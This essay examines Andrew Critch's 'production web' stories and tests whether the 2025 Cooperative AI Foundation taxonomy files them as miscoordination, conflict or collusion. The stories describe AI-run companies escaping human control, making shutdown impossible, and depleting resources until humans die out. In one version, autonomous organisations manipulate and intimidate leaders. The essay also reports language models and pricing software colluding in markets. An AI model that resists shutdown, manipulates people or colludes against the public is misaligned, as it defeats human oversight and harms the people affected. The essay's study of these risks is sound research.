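# How 2025 multi-agent risk taxonomies classify production-web failures

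## What happens in the production web stories?

The production web is a scenario for human extinction in which companies automate, come to trade mostly with one another and escape human control, without any single company or AI system causing the outcome. It comes from four short stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Andrew Critch (2021), an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021. A future with one dominant AI-enabled power is called unipolar, and a future with several is called multipolar. Critch and Russell (2023) noted in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, that research papers had mainly studied the misalignment of one advanced AI, meaning a mismatch between its goals and those of the people it should serve.

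Several taxonomies of multi-agent failure appeared in 2025. In February, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI, published the one that readers of Critch's post probably know best. This taxonomy sorts the risks of interacting AI agents into three failure modes and seven risk factors. Whether the production web fits any of these categories depends on plot details, such as the companies' goals and when people can no longer intervene.

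The stories are scenarios, not forecasts. Critch discusses what would explain the catastrophe if one of them came true, takes no position on how fast it could happen, and claims only that at least a few processes of this type could threaten human existence. He later estimated, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), a roughly 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and dies out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that humanity survives that stage, gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI and then dies out. Unlike the 2021 stories, this slower path, which he calls industrial dehumanization, involves a minority of people who accept the replacement of humanity and gain power as it proceeds, so the 50% is not a probability for any of the four stories.

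### The first story, step by step

Version 1a, which Critch labels "management first", is the template for the others. He wrote it as a continuous narrative, but it can be divided into seven steps.

1. Firms adopt management software. AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies build "management assistants" on it. The software analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, communications and personal relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can hand over almost their whole job by letting the software direct their staff, down to resolving conflicts.

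2. Firms that automate less fall behind. Variants of the software spread through nearly every industry and take over management jobs at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. A company that keeps its decisions in human hands loses ground, so every company comes under strong pressure to automate further.

3. Automated firms trade mainly with each other. The most automated firms close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively. A small economy forms among mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company. Its robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. The web can now operate with no input from companies outside it. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that can write software, including upgrades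 to the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

4. The firms' real objectives are opaque trained parameters. An observer could loosely describe each company as maximizing production in its sector. What actually steers it is a large network of numerical parameters, which training tuned to yield productive business practices in the early days of the software boom.

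5. Boards, regulators and courts lose their grip. Goods and services become very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they depend on. Even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Lawsuits fail too, because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard, which looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying a flood of cheap products.

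6. Dependence and defences make shutdown impossible. People eventually become certain that the companies have been pursuing objectives at odds with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and bound up with basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people.

7. Resources that humans need run out. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen are critical to people and not to machines. Production gradually depletes or destroys them until humans can no longer survive.

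Step 3 gives the web its name. A builder needs steel, land, power and machines; the web contains a supplier for each, and the suppliers need buildings. Critch's post diagrams most of these companies, and he later described the diagram as the minimal set of industries needed to remove humans from the economy entirely, both as producers and as consumers. Removing them as consumers matters more, because factories without workers still serve people as long as people are the final customers. When Critch and Russell reprinted a diagram of the web, they concluded in the caption that economic activity could then be completely decoupled from serving human values.

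Most of the story reads like good economic news. Prices fall, displaced workers retire in comfort, and nobody attacks anybody. Critch devotes most of the text to how the web forms and a single sentence to how it kills everyone. Version 1a does not explain who built the defences in step 6 or whom they were built against.

### Three variations on the plot

In version 1b, "engineering first", the algorithm writes code from plain-language instructions, and the first product is a coding assistant. Engineers automate their own work before managers automate theirs, and chief technology officers are the executives at risk. Companies still have to negotiate with customers and each other, so some use the coding assistant to produce negotiation software. A company in the web later builds a "manager assistant", which decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. Managers and engineers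 swap places in steps 1 to 3, and Critch repeats the first story from step 4 onward.

Version 1c changes step 5. Banks struggle with the volume of transactions, some of them automate, and the production web companies take their business to the automated ones. Governments also demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies and their banks spend, how the spending relates to business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries do the same or become less important. States compete here as firms did in step 2, so better regulators do not prevent this outcome as long as they compete with each other. Version 1c also adds detail to step 6, in which some people ask their governments to shut the web down, and the governments find no way to do it short of civil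 war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The plot of Version 1d takes a little over a year. Its actors are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are run by software that makes and enforces agreements through automatic contracts. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and, to encourage its use, gives away automated bargaining software. Five DAOs exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many of them can reliably predict and handle human institutions, including the stock market, and by day 150 DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO starts a housing programme that reaches 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year. In the second year three DAOs cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out. At that rate one factory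 would become about 280,000 in a week if none shut down.

In the fast version, unlike the slow ones, the DAOs deliberately manage people. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information about companies to make them more willing to deal. Homeowners receive cars and yachts that deter them from supporting regulation. When a DAO brokers a worldwide agreement to scrap nuclear weapons, armed drones visit some leaders to encourage them to comply. The DAOs also deal strategically with each other: the three that build factories agree to divide the planet and the space above it into sectors, then fortify their sectors in case of a later war. Version 1d therefore explains the defences that version 1a leaves unexplained. The DAOs first build them as protection against rivals, but the defences end up working against humans too.

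All four versions keep the trained, opaque objectives of step 4 and end with the same words about farmland, water and oxygen. Critch describes the first two as both moving from less automation to more, while human control and finally human existence decline.

### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch wrote several versions of the production web story to illustrate the robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. He defines it as a process among many agents with a robust tendency to play out regardless of which agents execute which steps.

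His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker is briefly distracted, the rest keep heading for the restaurant and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, since the people at the front choose the path and the people at the back follow, but who is at the front may change many times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to separate the friend from the group.

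Critch suspects that something similar holds for AI catastrophes. Aligning or shutting down a particular system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society around it. He therefore treats preventing dangerous RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result. He advises against treating the processes themselves as agents.

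The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, but nobody in the production web has to want step 7, and the board members in step 5 are plainly uneasy about where things are going. A RAAP can lead to an outcome that its participants chose or to one that they would all reject.

Critch also applies the idea outside markets, in a pair of "flash war" stories where two countries each build AI systems to watch the other's weapons. In one, the systems retaliate automatically; in the other, human officers have public instructions to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both stories, a malfunction sets off a war that kills everyone. The human in the loop makes no difference because the officers carry out the same process as the automatic systems, deterring one major threat with another. A better detection system would make the war less likely, and Critch accepts that the same event can be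 both an accident and a RAAP.

### Competitive pressure as a control loop

If a process keeps reaching the same result through different agents, something must be correcting the deviations. Critch attributes this to a control loop. A thermostat is the standard example. When an open window cools the room, the heating comes on and returns the temperature to its setting, no matter who opened the window. In the production web, the loop is the competitive pressure to produce. A firm that slows down to keep humans in charge loses business to faster firms. It then either speeds up again or shrinks, and in both cases fast, automated firms end up with a larger share of production.

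This is why the order of events matters little. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in version 1a and after them in 1b, but the pressure to automate the remaining profession persists in both. New digital currencies replace the banks in 1a, while the banks automate themselves in 1c, and either way machines end up managing the money. Critch claims that someone who identifies the loop can predict a general feature of the future, such as the replacement of people by automated systems, without knowing how it will come about, and can also try to change it. The stories illustrate this claim but don't test it, because one author gave them all the same ending. A reviewer of the post also objected that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time.

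Critch counts as a RAAP the race to the bottom in which any AI company that keeps its safety standards falls behind. He cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a similar race formally. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

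Suppose that no team knows any capability, its own included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this stands the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams cause a disaster half the time and five teams cause one four times in five. Halve the enmity between the two teams and the risk falls to zero. No team's identity enters the formula. A team could drop out and a similar one take its place, and the danger would be the same. The model does describe a race with a finish line and one winner, however, whereas firms in the production web compete without end, so it supports the general idea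 of the loop more than the particular plot.

Two other ideas that Critch credits are closer to the stories. One is the "ascended economy", a term he attributes to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2016, Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other indefinitely without a human customer. Alexander thought such loops would arise only by accident, and did not expect the future to look like this. The other idea is structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that sorting harms into accidents and misuse misses cases where incentives push even competent, well-meaning people into danger, and where changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically the same. They wrote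 that it may be more useful to ask why a slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche. Critch thinks they pay too little attention to the control loops that keep such situations going. He also notes that competition does not always make safety worse, and cites Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation. According to Gupta's (2020) summary, its preliminary findings pointed to a gentle race to the top on safety.

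### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch offers two ways to explain the catastrophe if one of the slow stories came true. The agent-focused explanation is that the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant part and none primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production set off processes that first excluded humans from controlling the world and then from existing in it. Neither explanation identifies a single culprit, and they differ in whether they describe the participants or the pressure on them.

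The agent-focused and agent-agnostic views lead to different remedies. An agent-focused approach would try to give every agent a strong enough preference against human marginalization and extinction. This means intervening at step 4 of the seven, where training determines what the companies pursue. The agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. It applies at step 2 and, in version 1c, also to the countries that undercut each other's rules.

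Critch writes that the two views are no more contradictory than chemistry and biology are as descriptions of the human body, and he calls both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary". The race model also allows for both. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, which changes how the teams regard each other, and merging teams, which reduces their number.

The second remedy is less developed. Critch concedes that nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, or what would convince the parties in it that a new arrangement is more cooperative than their current one.

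## How did the stories reach the Cooperative AI Foundation's report?

Critch sketched the production web nine months before he named it, and published a revised version two years after that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy, followed in February 2025. It never uses the phrase "production web" and does not cite Critch's 2021 post, but it cites both the early sketch and the later revision. The story was therefore available to Hammond, Chan and colleagues in two versions that differ from the original.

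### The first sketch

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020) examines 29 directions of technical research that might help humanity survive AI. Its central concept is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if it would transform the world and humans could not stop it. Critch and Krueger argue that humans could not survive most of the states the Earth might end up in, so a prepotent technology that nobody has worked to make safe will probably leave the Earth in a state that kills us.

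One risk on their list is the economic displacement of humans. In this scenario, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. These corporations outcompete human institutions, and some eventually move into mining, oil drilling and forestry to supply the others with raw materials. If some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people, humans lose the leverage they had as trading partners. The machine economy is then prepotent as a whole, and its resource use or waste endangers humans unless the leading corporations coordinate to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to anything humans produce.

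This passage already contains four of the seven steps: firms that automate less lose out (2), automated firms sustain one another (3), nobody can stop them (6) and resources run out (7). It doesn't include management software, opaque trained objectives or overwhelmed board members. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch listed it among earlier successes of agent-agnostic thinking and described it as a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction.

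Critch and Krueger also expect many AI systems rather than one. They argue that once one person can effectively delegate a task to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will want to build their own. Many people will then be delegating to many systems. They think it wise to study this situation before the world enters it, but they don't predict that people will fail to cope. They offer the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage that certain chemicals do to the ozone layer. Their worrying precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms made the US stock market fall suddenly.

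### A parallel agenda for cooperation

Six months later, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new research field. The paper was written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It contains no extinction story, but a footnote mentions ARCHES as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasizes cooperation, and the acknowledgements thank Critch.

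Dafoe and colleagues' paper matters here because it arranges situations by how far the agents' interests coincide. They range from pure common interest, where whatever helps one agent helps the others, to pure conflict, where whatever helps one hurts the others, with mixed-motive situations in between. If two players have two options each and rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Machine learning researchers had nonetheless given a lot of attention to pure conflict, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the multi-agent work that their papers cited, compared with 2% in economics.

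They also leave alignment largely outside the field, because cooperative AI takes the agents' fundamental preferences as given. They call the relation between a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) and its AI system "vertical", and the relation between several principals "horizontal". Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal relations. The production web involves both a vertical problem, when a company's software pursues something its owners never wanted, and a horizontal one, the pressure that rival companies put on each other.

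In the post, Critch welcomed the paper as a rare meeting point between technical work on extinction risk and on group processes. Critch pointed out that one co-author, Joel Leibo, was a DeepMind researcher from outside the company's safety team, and hoped for more such crossovers. Leibo, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the 2025 report, and Leibo and Hughes helped lead the report's section on conflict.

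### How the story changed in 2023

TASRA retells the production web at length. Critch and Russell call it "Story 1b" and place it under Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". Their taxonomy is a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Its first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm is Type 1. The other five types cover harms from technology with unified creators, and they differ in what those creators expected and intended.

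ARCHES has a similar tree, whose first question is also whether a single team was responsible, and the machine economy falls on the same branch. Up to 2023, then, the story's classification was stable and depended on who had made the technology, not on what the companies wanted from one another.

The plot is largely the same, but several steps have changed. The software that replaces engineers now arrives before the web forms, and freight and logistics companies join the web. The idealists, who launch the autonomous corporations in ARCHES, now run the companies that insist on keeping human workers, and these companies go out of business. Digital currencies and the consumer welfare standard are gone from step 5, though auditors still cannot understand what the companies are doing.

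Step 4 changes more. The companies now pursue an ill-defined mix of profitability, size, market share and social status instead of loosely maximizing production. The software's parameters are as opaque as before, but they now encode recognisably human goals, which the software learned by imitating business leaders.

In the revised story, extinction is no longer certain. Resources run down and the climate deteriorates until humanity's existence is under threat, and people then have to decide together when and how to physically stop the web. At best they shut it down and then face decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. At worst they fight the companies, or die out before they can organise a defence. This seems to conflict with an earlier sentence, kept almost unchanged from 2021, which says that people are unable to stop the companies from operating. Perhaps that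 sentence now refers only to peaceful means. Either way, people in the revised story have a collective decision to make and can get it wrong, whereas by the end of version 1a they have nothing left to decide.

Critch and Russell also explain step 3 more clearly than the post does. Companies compete to act faster, and one way to do so is to prefer trading partners that are also fully automated. A closed economy can form without anyone planning it, because each firm is only avoiding slow customers and suppliers. Once the economy is closed, neither production nor consumption gives the companies a reason to protect people.

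The post had deliberately put problems before solutions, but TASRA proposes some solutions. Governments would regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs, and companies might have to file auditable reports on their use of computing power. One or more institutions would monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, look for self-contained production webs, and check whether humanity could still shut the system down or redirect it. Critch and Russell concede that this oversight would need a technical discipline that does not exist yet.

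The Cooperative AI Foundation's report does not use the term RAAP, and its reference list contains neither the 2021 post nor ARCHES. TASRA includes the production web story and describes the competition behind it, but it gives no general theory of processes that continue regardless of which agents take part.

### What the 2025 report cites

| Work | What it contains of the story | Which earlier works in this table it cites |
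|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger, June 2020 | An unnamed sketch | – |
| Dafoe and colleagues, December 2020 | Nothing | Critch and Krueger |
| Critch's post, March 2021 | Four versions | Both |
| Critch and Russell, June 2023 | One revised version | None |
| Hammond and colleagues, February 2025 | Nothing by name | All except Critch's post |

The February 2025 report's reference list includes three works with Critch as first author: ARCHES, TASRA and a 2022 paper on game theory that he wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. Dennis also co-wrote the report. The list omits the post but includes others from the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, so informal publication doesn't explain the omission.

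The Cooperative AI Foundation's report cites ARCHES on three pages. The citations on two of those pages support nearly the same point, that disaster remains possible even if every AI system is aligned with its own principal. TASRA appears on two pages, once to support a brief mention of "loss of control".

The remaining citation covers both works together and is the closest the 2025 report comes to discussing the production web. In their review of related work, Hammond and colleagues say the two works frame catastrophic risks in terms of delegation and responsibility. They credit the works with "illuminating vignettes of possible catastrophes" and say they want more concrete examples "at a more modest scale". The sentence does not single out the production web, which is one of several vignettes (TASRA alone has seven stories). Hammond and colleagues consider the closest work to their own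 to be a 2019 paper by David Manheim, not Critch's work. Manheim's paper describes multi-agent failures as the result of pushing an imperfect model too hard.

### How the 2025 report is built

The project began with discussions in 2023 between the foundation's researchers and members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the case studies came from a hackathon that year. The report has 44 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim, according to a note on its first page. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, an announcement of 19 February 2025, describes the report as a first step and states that most of the dynamics in it have not yet emerged.

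Hammond and colleagues first distinguish three failure modes by asking whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives coincide. When cooperation is wanted, agents with the same objective can miscoordinate, and agents with partly different objectives can end up in conflict. When cooperation is unwanted, as between competitors in a market, the failure is collusion. Agents with completely opposed objectives have no joint gain to pursue, so there is no cooperation that could fail.

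Seven risk factors follow: information asymmetries between agents, network effects, selection pressures on agents, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency in groups, and threats to multi-agent security. These are mechanisms that can lead to failure, largely regardless of the agents' goals. The factors can overlap, and the authors do not claim that the list is complete.

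Thirteen case studies illustrate the categories, and a table shows which categories each case involves. Five of the thirteen have risk factors marked but no failure mode, including the flash crash, which is listed under network effects and destabilising dynamics. A scenario can therefore fit the taxonomy without being a case of miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

One of the authors' own experiments illustrates the "modest scale". They trained one language model on US driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The harm is a delayed ambulance, and anyone can rerun the test.

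Most of this structure existed by December 2023, when Hammond (2023) presented the work in progress in a talk also titled *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Hammond described the two questions and the resulting failure modes, with tragedies of the commons as an example of what goes wrong under mixed motives. He also listed eight risk factors. One was problems with training data, which the published report no longer treats as a separate factor. It discusses undesirable dispositions learned from human data under selection pressures instead. Another was "emergent behavior" in large populations of agents. The report calls this factor emergent agency, which is a stronger notion because it covers goals that belong to a group as well as patterns in what the group does. Hammond did not mention Critch or the stories in the talk.

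### What the scope rules do to a long story

Hammond and colleagues set out rules for what they cover. They do not apply them to the production web, but a reader can.

The strictest rule excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and the report explicitly puts the alignment problem in that group. This removes most of step 4, because a company run by software with opaque objectives has an alignment problem whether or not it trades with other such companies. The rule probably removes step 1 too, since a manager can hand a job over to one program without involving a second. The parts that remain, mainly steps 2 and 3, depend on several firms acting on one another.

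Another rule is to identify specific mechanisms by which risks could emerge. A plot contains a sequence of these mechanisms, so the taxonomy covers it in separate pieces. The report also takes a mainly technical perspective. The boards, auditors and courts in step 5 are a matter of governance, and the report covers regulation and legal liability outside the ten categories, in a later chapter on implications.

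The 2025 report also favors real events, earlier research or new experiments over "merely hypothetical speculation". Comparing it with TASRA shows the effect. Critch and Russell opened their discussion of Type 1 with the flash crash, in which the market lost over a trillion dollars within minutes before humans reversed the damage, then used fiction to show how much worse such an event could get. The 2025 report includes the flash crash but no equivalent fiction. For step 7, it uses a benchmark in which language models share simulated fisheries and pastures and often exhaust them.

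However, the authors ask for real examples only "wherever possible". They kept emergent agency as a category, although they admit in their conclusion that it is hard to test with current systems, even in toy settings. A closed economy of automated firms is just as hard to test, so the lack of a real case cannot by itself explain why such an economy has no category of its own.

### Influence and resemblance

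Parts of the 2025 report resemble the stories. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous, adaptive agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, citing material from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is close to step 2. Their warning about "accountability diffusion" when several AI systems make decisions together resembles TASRA's Type 1, but they cite research on diffusion of responsibility and the bystander effect in human groups. The flash crash appears in ARCHES, TASRA and the 2025 report, but it is such a common example that the overlap is little evidence of influence.

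Personal connections don't establish whether the production web shaped a particular category either. Dennis had written a paper with Critch, and Critch had praised Leibo's work by name, so some of the authors very probably knew Critch's thinking. The acknowledgments include Allan Dafoe but not Critch.

The citations show that Critch's work helped support one premise of the 2025 report, that aligning each AI system separately is not enough. The report's failure modes more likely came from the scale from common to conflicting interests that Dafoe and colleagues used in 2020. That scale comes from game theory and is much older than either work. Hammond and colleagues present collusion as their addition to earlier agendas on cooperative AI, though the 2020 paper had already discussed it briefly as a possible downside of cooperative skill.

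## Is the production web miscoordination, conflict or collusion?

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion differ in what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate, and the production web stories are vague about both. The companies only "loosely" maximize production, and for most of the plot people are glad that the companies trade with each other. To classify the stories, a reader has to fill in some numbers, and different numbers lead to different labels.

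### Rivals that want the same thing

Miscoordination is the easiest label to rule out for the companies. It requires a shared objective, and Hammond and colleagues interpret this strictly: agents must win or lose together, as teammates do, rather than compete for a prize only one can win. Every company in the web aims to maximize production, but two cement makers don't share an objective in this sense because they disagree about which of them should get the next order.

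Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination is most likely where one principal sets several agents to work on a single task. It could happen inside a production web company if its management software ordered a new plant while its engineering software was closing the site. The company would lose money and a better organised rival would take its orders, but this would not bring the web closer to step 7.

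The term "miscoordination" suits the humans better. Almost everyone in the stories would rather survive, and in Critch and Russell's revised version people have to decide together when and how to stop the companies. If they fail because each government waits for another to go first, they miscoordinate in the everyday sense. This is also close to the technical sense, because Hammond and colleagues allow the term for agents whose objectives overlap a lot but aren't identical. Version 1c is less clear, since the countries that host the companies profit from them. In either version, miscoordination describes how people fail to stop the companies, but not how the danger arose.

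Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, although they still see risks in the near term. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from what the agents want, and they warn in a footnote that more capable agents may make the outcome worse. The production-web stories fit this warning, since the companies get better at negotiating as the plot goes on and people end up worse off.

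### One market, two ways of keeping score

In the 2025 report, conflict covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier when the agents' objectives partly differ, even if no agent attacks another. Hammond and colleagues give war and legal disputes as examples, but also the depletion of a shared natural resource and a race to the bottom on legislation, which is the kind of race countries run in version 1c.

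In an invented example of the test, two competing firms each choose whether to keep humans in control of their decisions or to automate them. The table gives two sets of scores for the four possible results, with firm 1's score first.

| What the firms do | Score by the owners' long-run interests | Score by output |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human control | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only firm 1 automates | 4, 0 | 4, 2 |
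| Only firm 2 automates | 0, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Both automate | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |

The human owners want profits, but they also want to keep living in a world that people control. If firm 2 keeps human control, firm 1 scores 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If firm 2 automates, firm 1 scores 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. Firm 1 does better by automating in both cases, and the same is true for firm 2, so both automate and score 1, even though both would have scored 3 if neither had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result is conflict in the report's sense. The game is a fair model of step 2 for a single pair of firms, but it leaves out how automation spreads through an industry.

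The classification depends heavily on the score of 4 for automating alone. If that score were only 2, a firm's owner would rather keep human control as long as the rival did the same. The firms could then end up with 1 each only through mistrust. That is closer to miscoordination, and a believable promise would solve it. Critch's story rules this version out, because the cautious companies fall behind.

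Output is closer to what the companies' software pursues. When firms are scored on output, automating is still better whatever the rival does. A firm that automates scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival doesn't automate, and 5 instead of 2 if its rival does. But now both firms finish with 5, the highest score either can get. The increase from 4 to 5 represents step 3, in which an automated firm does better when it can deal with other automated firms.

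Suppose the public scores 3 when both firms keep human control and 0 when both automate. Even with the public counted as a third party, full automation is still on the frontier, so it is not a failure under the test for conflict. An outcome is off the frontier only if someone could gain without anyone else losing, and every alternative to full automation reduces both firms' output. This holds however low the public's score falls.

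Economists do not use the Pareto frontier to measure fairness, so this is not a flaw in the concept. Adding up the scores would not help either, because the total rises from 9 to 10. Hammond and colleagues mention the welfare of groups of agents, but they explain in a footnote that they mean how far the agents achieve their objectives, not anyone's wellbeing.

The classification could change if the public were able to compensate the firms for keeping humans in charge. Suppose human control is worth 7 to the public instead of 3, and the public transfers 2.5 to each firm in exchange for it. Each firm would then have 5.5 and the public 2, so all three would do better than under full automation, which gives the firms 5 each and the public 0. Full automation would then lie off the frontier and count as conflict. When human control is worth only 3 to the public, the public cannot make up the 2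 points that each firm would lose.

This matters for the production-web story because, as in Critch and Krueger's sketch, people lose their bargaining power once the machine economy can sustain itself. Before then, a deal that suits everyone may exist, and failing to reach it is conflict. Afterwards there may be no such deal, in which case the outcome becomes Pareto-efficient at the same time as it becomes deadly.

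The 2025 report gives some support to both ways of scoring, since its overview mentions agents that work together to achieve their own goals "or the goals of those who deployed them". The two ways give the same result only if the agents have the same goals as their deployers, and whether they do is a separate problem.

### A resource that the companies do not need

Step 7 looks at first like a clear case of conflict. Hammond and colleagues write that profit-seeking companies may soon deploy agents that use or manage common resources, such as communication networks, roads and natural resources. They add that without ways to govern these agents, the resources could quickly run out or remain accessible only to a few powerful actors.

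Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues that tested how 15 language models managed shared fisheries, shared pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues connect this with earlier work on repeated dilemmas, where overuse by one agent often leads the others to take more. The models are more than two years old, so the 54% figure is weak evidence about current systems.

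Step 7 also differs from GovSim in a way that newer models would not change. In GovSim, everyone who fishes the lake needs the fish, so they all lose if the stock collapses and would all gain from restraint. Their failure to restrain themselves is conflict. By contrast, a steel company in the production web that poisons a river loses nothing it needs. Economists call this kind of harm to someone outside the deal an externality.

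A group of companies could therefore be excellent at sharing the resources they all use and still fail to protect the atmosphere. The companies alone face no dilemma over it, so GovSim is evidence about step 7 only if the players include someone who needs air, such as the companies' human owners.

### Trade, restraint and collusion

If the output version of the example is not conflict, it might be collusion. Hammond and colleagues explain that collusion ordinarily means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't.

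They then loosen the ordinary meaning of collusion. It may be hard to say that simple AI systems intend to collude, and existing law may not forbid what they do. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may also blur when agents communicate in ways unlike ours. Most importantly for the production web, collusion in their sense can arise among agents with complementary interests, not only among rivals who overcome a temptation to compete. This can happen when certain kinds of cooperation are undesirable and the agents are "jointly *misaligned*".

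That clause seems to fit the output scoring, where both firms like full automation best and it harms the public. But cooperation is hard to find here, because each firm does better by automating whatever the other does, and would automate even if it had never heard of the other.

A cartel works differently, as a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues shows. In the experiment, which *Institutional AI* (2026) describes, language models ran two simulated firms that sold the same two products. One firm could make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The models chose how much to produce over 50 rounds, did not know when the game would end and could not send each other messages. In all 10 runs reported for these costs, each firm ended up with almost the whole market for the product it made more cheaply.

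Some specialisation is natural when costs differ, so the question is how much ordinary rivalry would produce. In the experiment, each product's price fell in a straight line from 100 as the firms sold more of it. If each firm chose its best quantity given the other's, both products would sell for about 63, and the firm with the higher cost would still make more than a third of the sales. If the firms instead split the markets completely and charged 70, the price a single low-cost seller would set, each would earn about a quarter more than under rivalry.

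But each firm could then raise its own profit by a further 11%, at least for a while, by selling some of the other firm's product too. Market division lasts only if both firms forgo this extra profit. In the two-firm example, by contrast, neither firm gives up anything when it automates. If collusion requires restraint, full automation is not collusion, however bad it is for the public.

Trade is a better candidate for the missing cooperation because it benefits both sides and makes up almost all of step 3. Hammond and colleagues describe markets as places where efficiency results from competition rather than cooperation. This is true of rival steel companies, but a market exists to let a steel company cooperate with the builder who buys from it. Most links in the production web connect suppliers with their buyers.

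Such trade becomes unwanted only partway through the scenario. During steps 3 to 5, people enjoy cheap goods and do not object to the contracts behind them. By step 6, they want the same contracts to stop. If collusion means cooperation that people do not want, the trade has become collusion by step 6, even though the companies have not changed their behavior.

Even a suspicious regulator would have trouble detecting collusion in the production web, because high prices are what typically expose price-fixing firms, and these companies sell at very low prices. Critch and Russell's version comes closer to an offence, because the companies prefer fully automated trading partners. This is still ordinary business as long as each company avoids slow partners for its own reasons. It would be a boycott if the companies agreed to refuse deals with human-run firms, but the stories include no such agreement.

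### What pricing software does in real and simulated markets

The best-known evidence of collusion between algorithms comes from German petrol stations. In 2017, many began to use adaptive pricing software that set prices from data such as past prices, competitors and the weather. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues cites a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins over regional wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in all markets with more than one. The 2025 report concludes that the software probably learned to collude. It also mentions signs of collusion over the most prominent offers on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

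A high price does not prove collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, though nobody was exploiting the book's readers.

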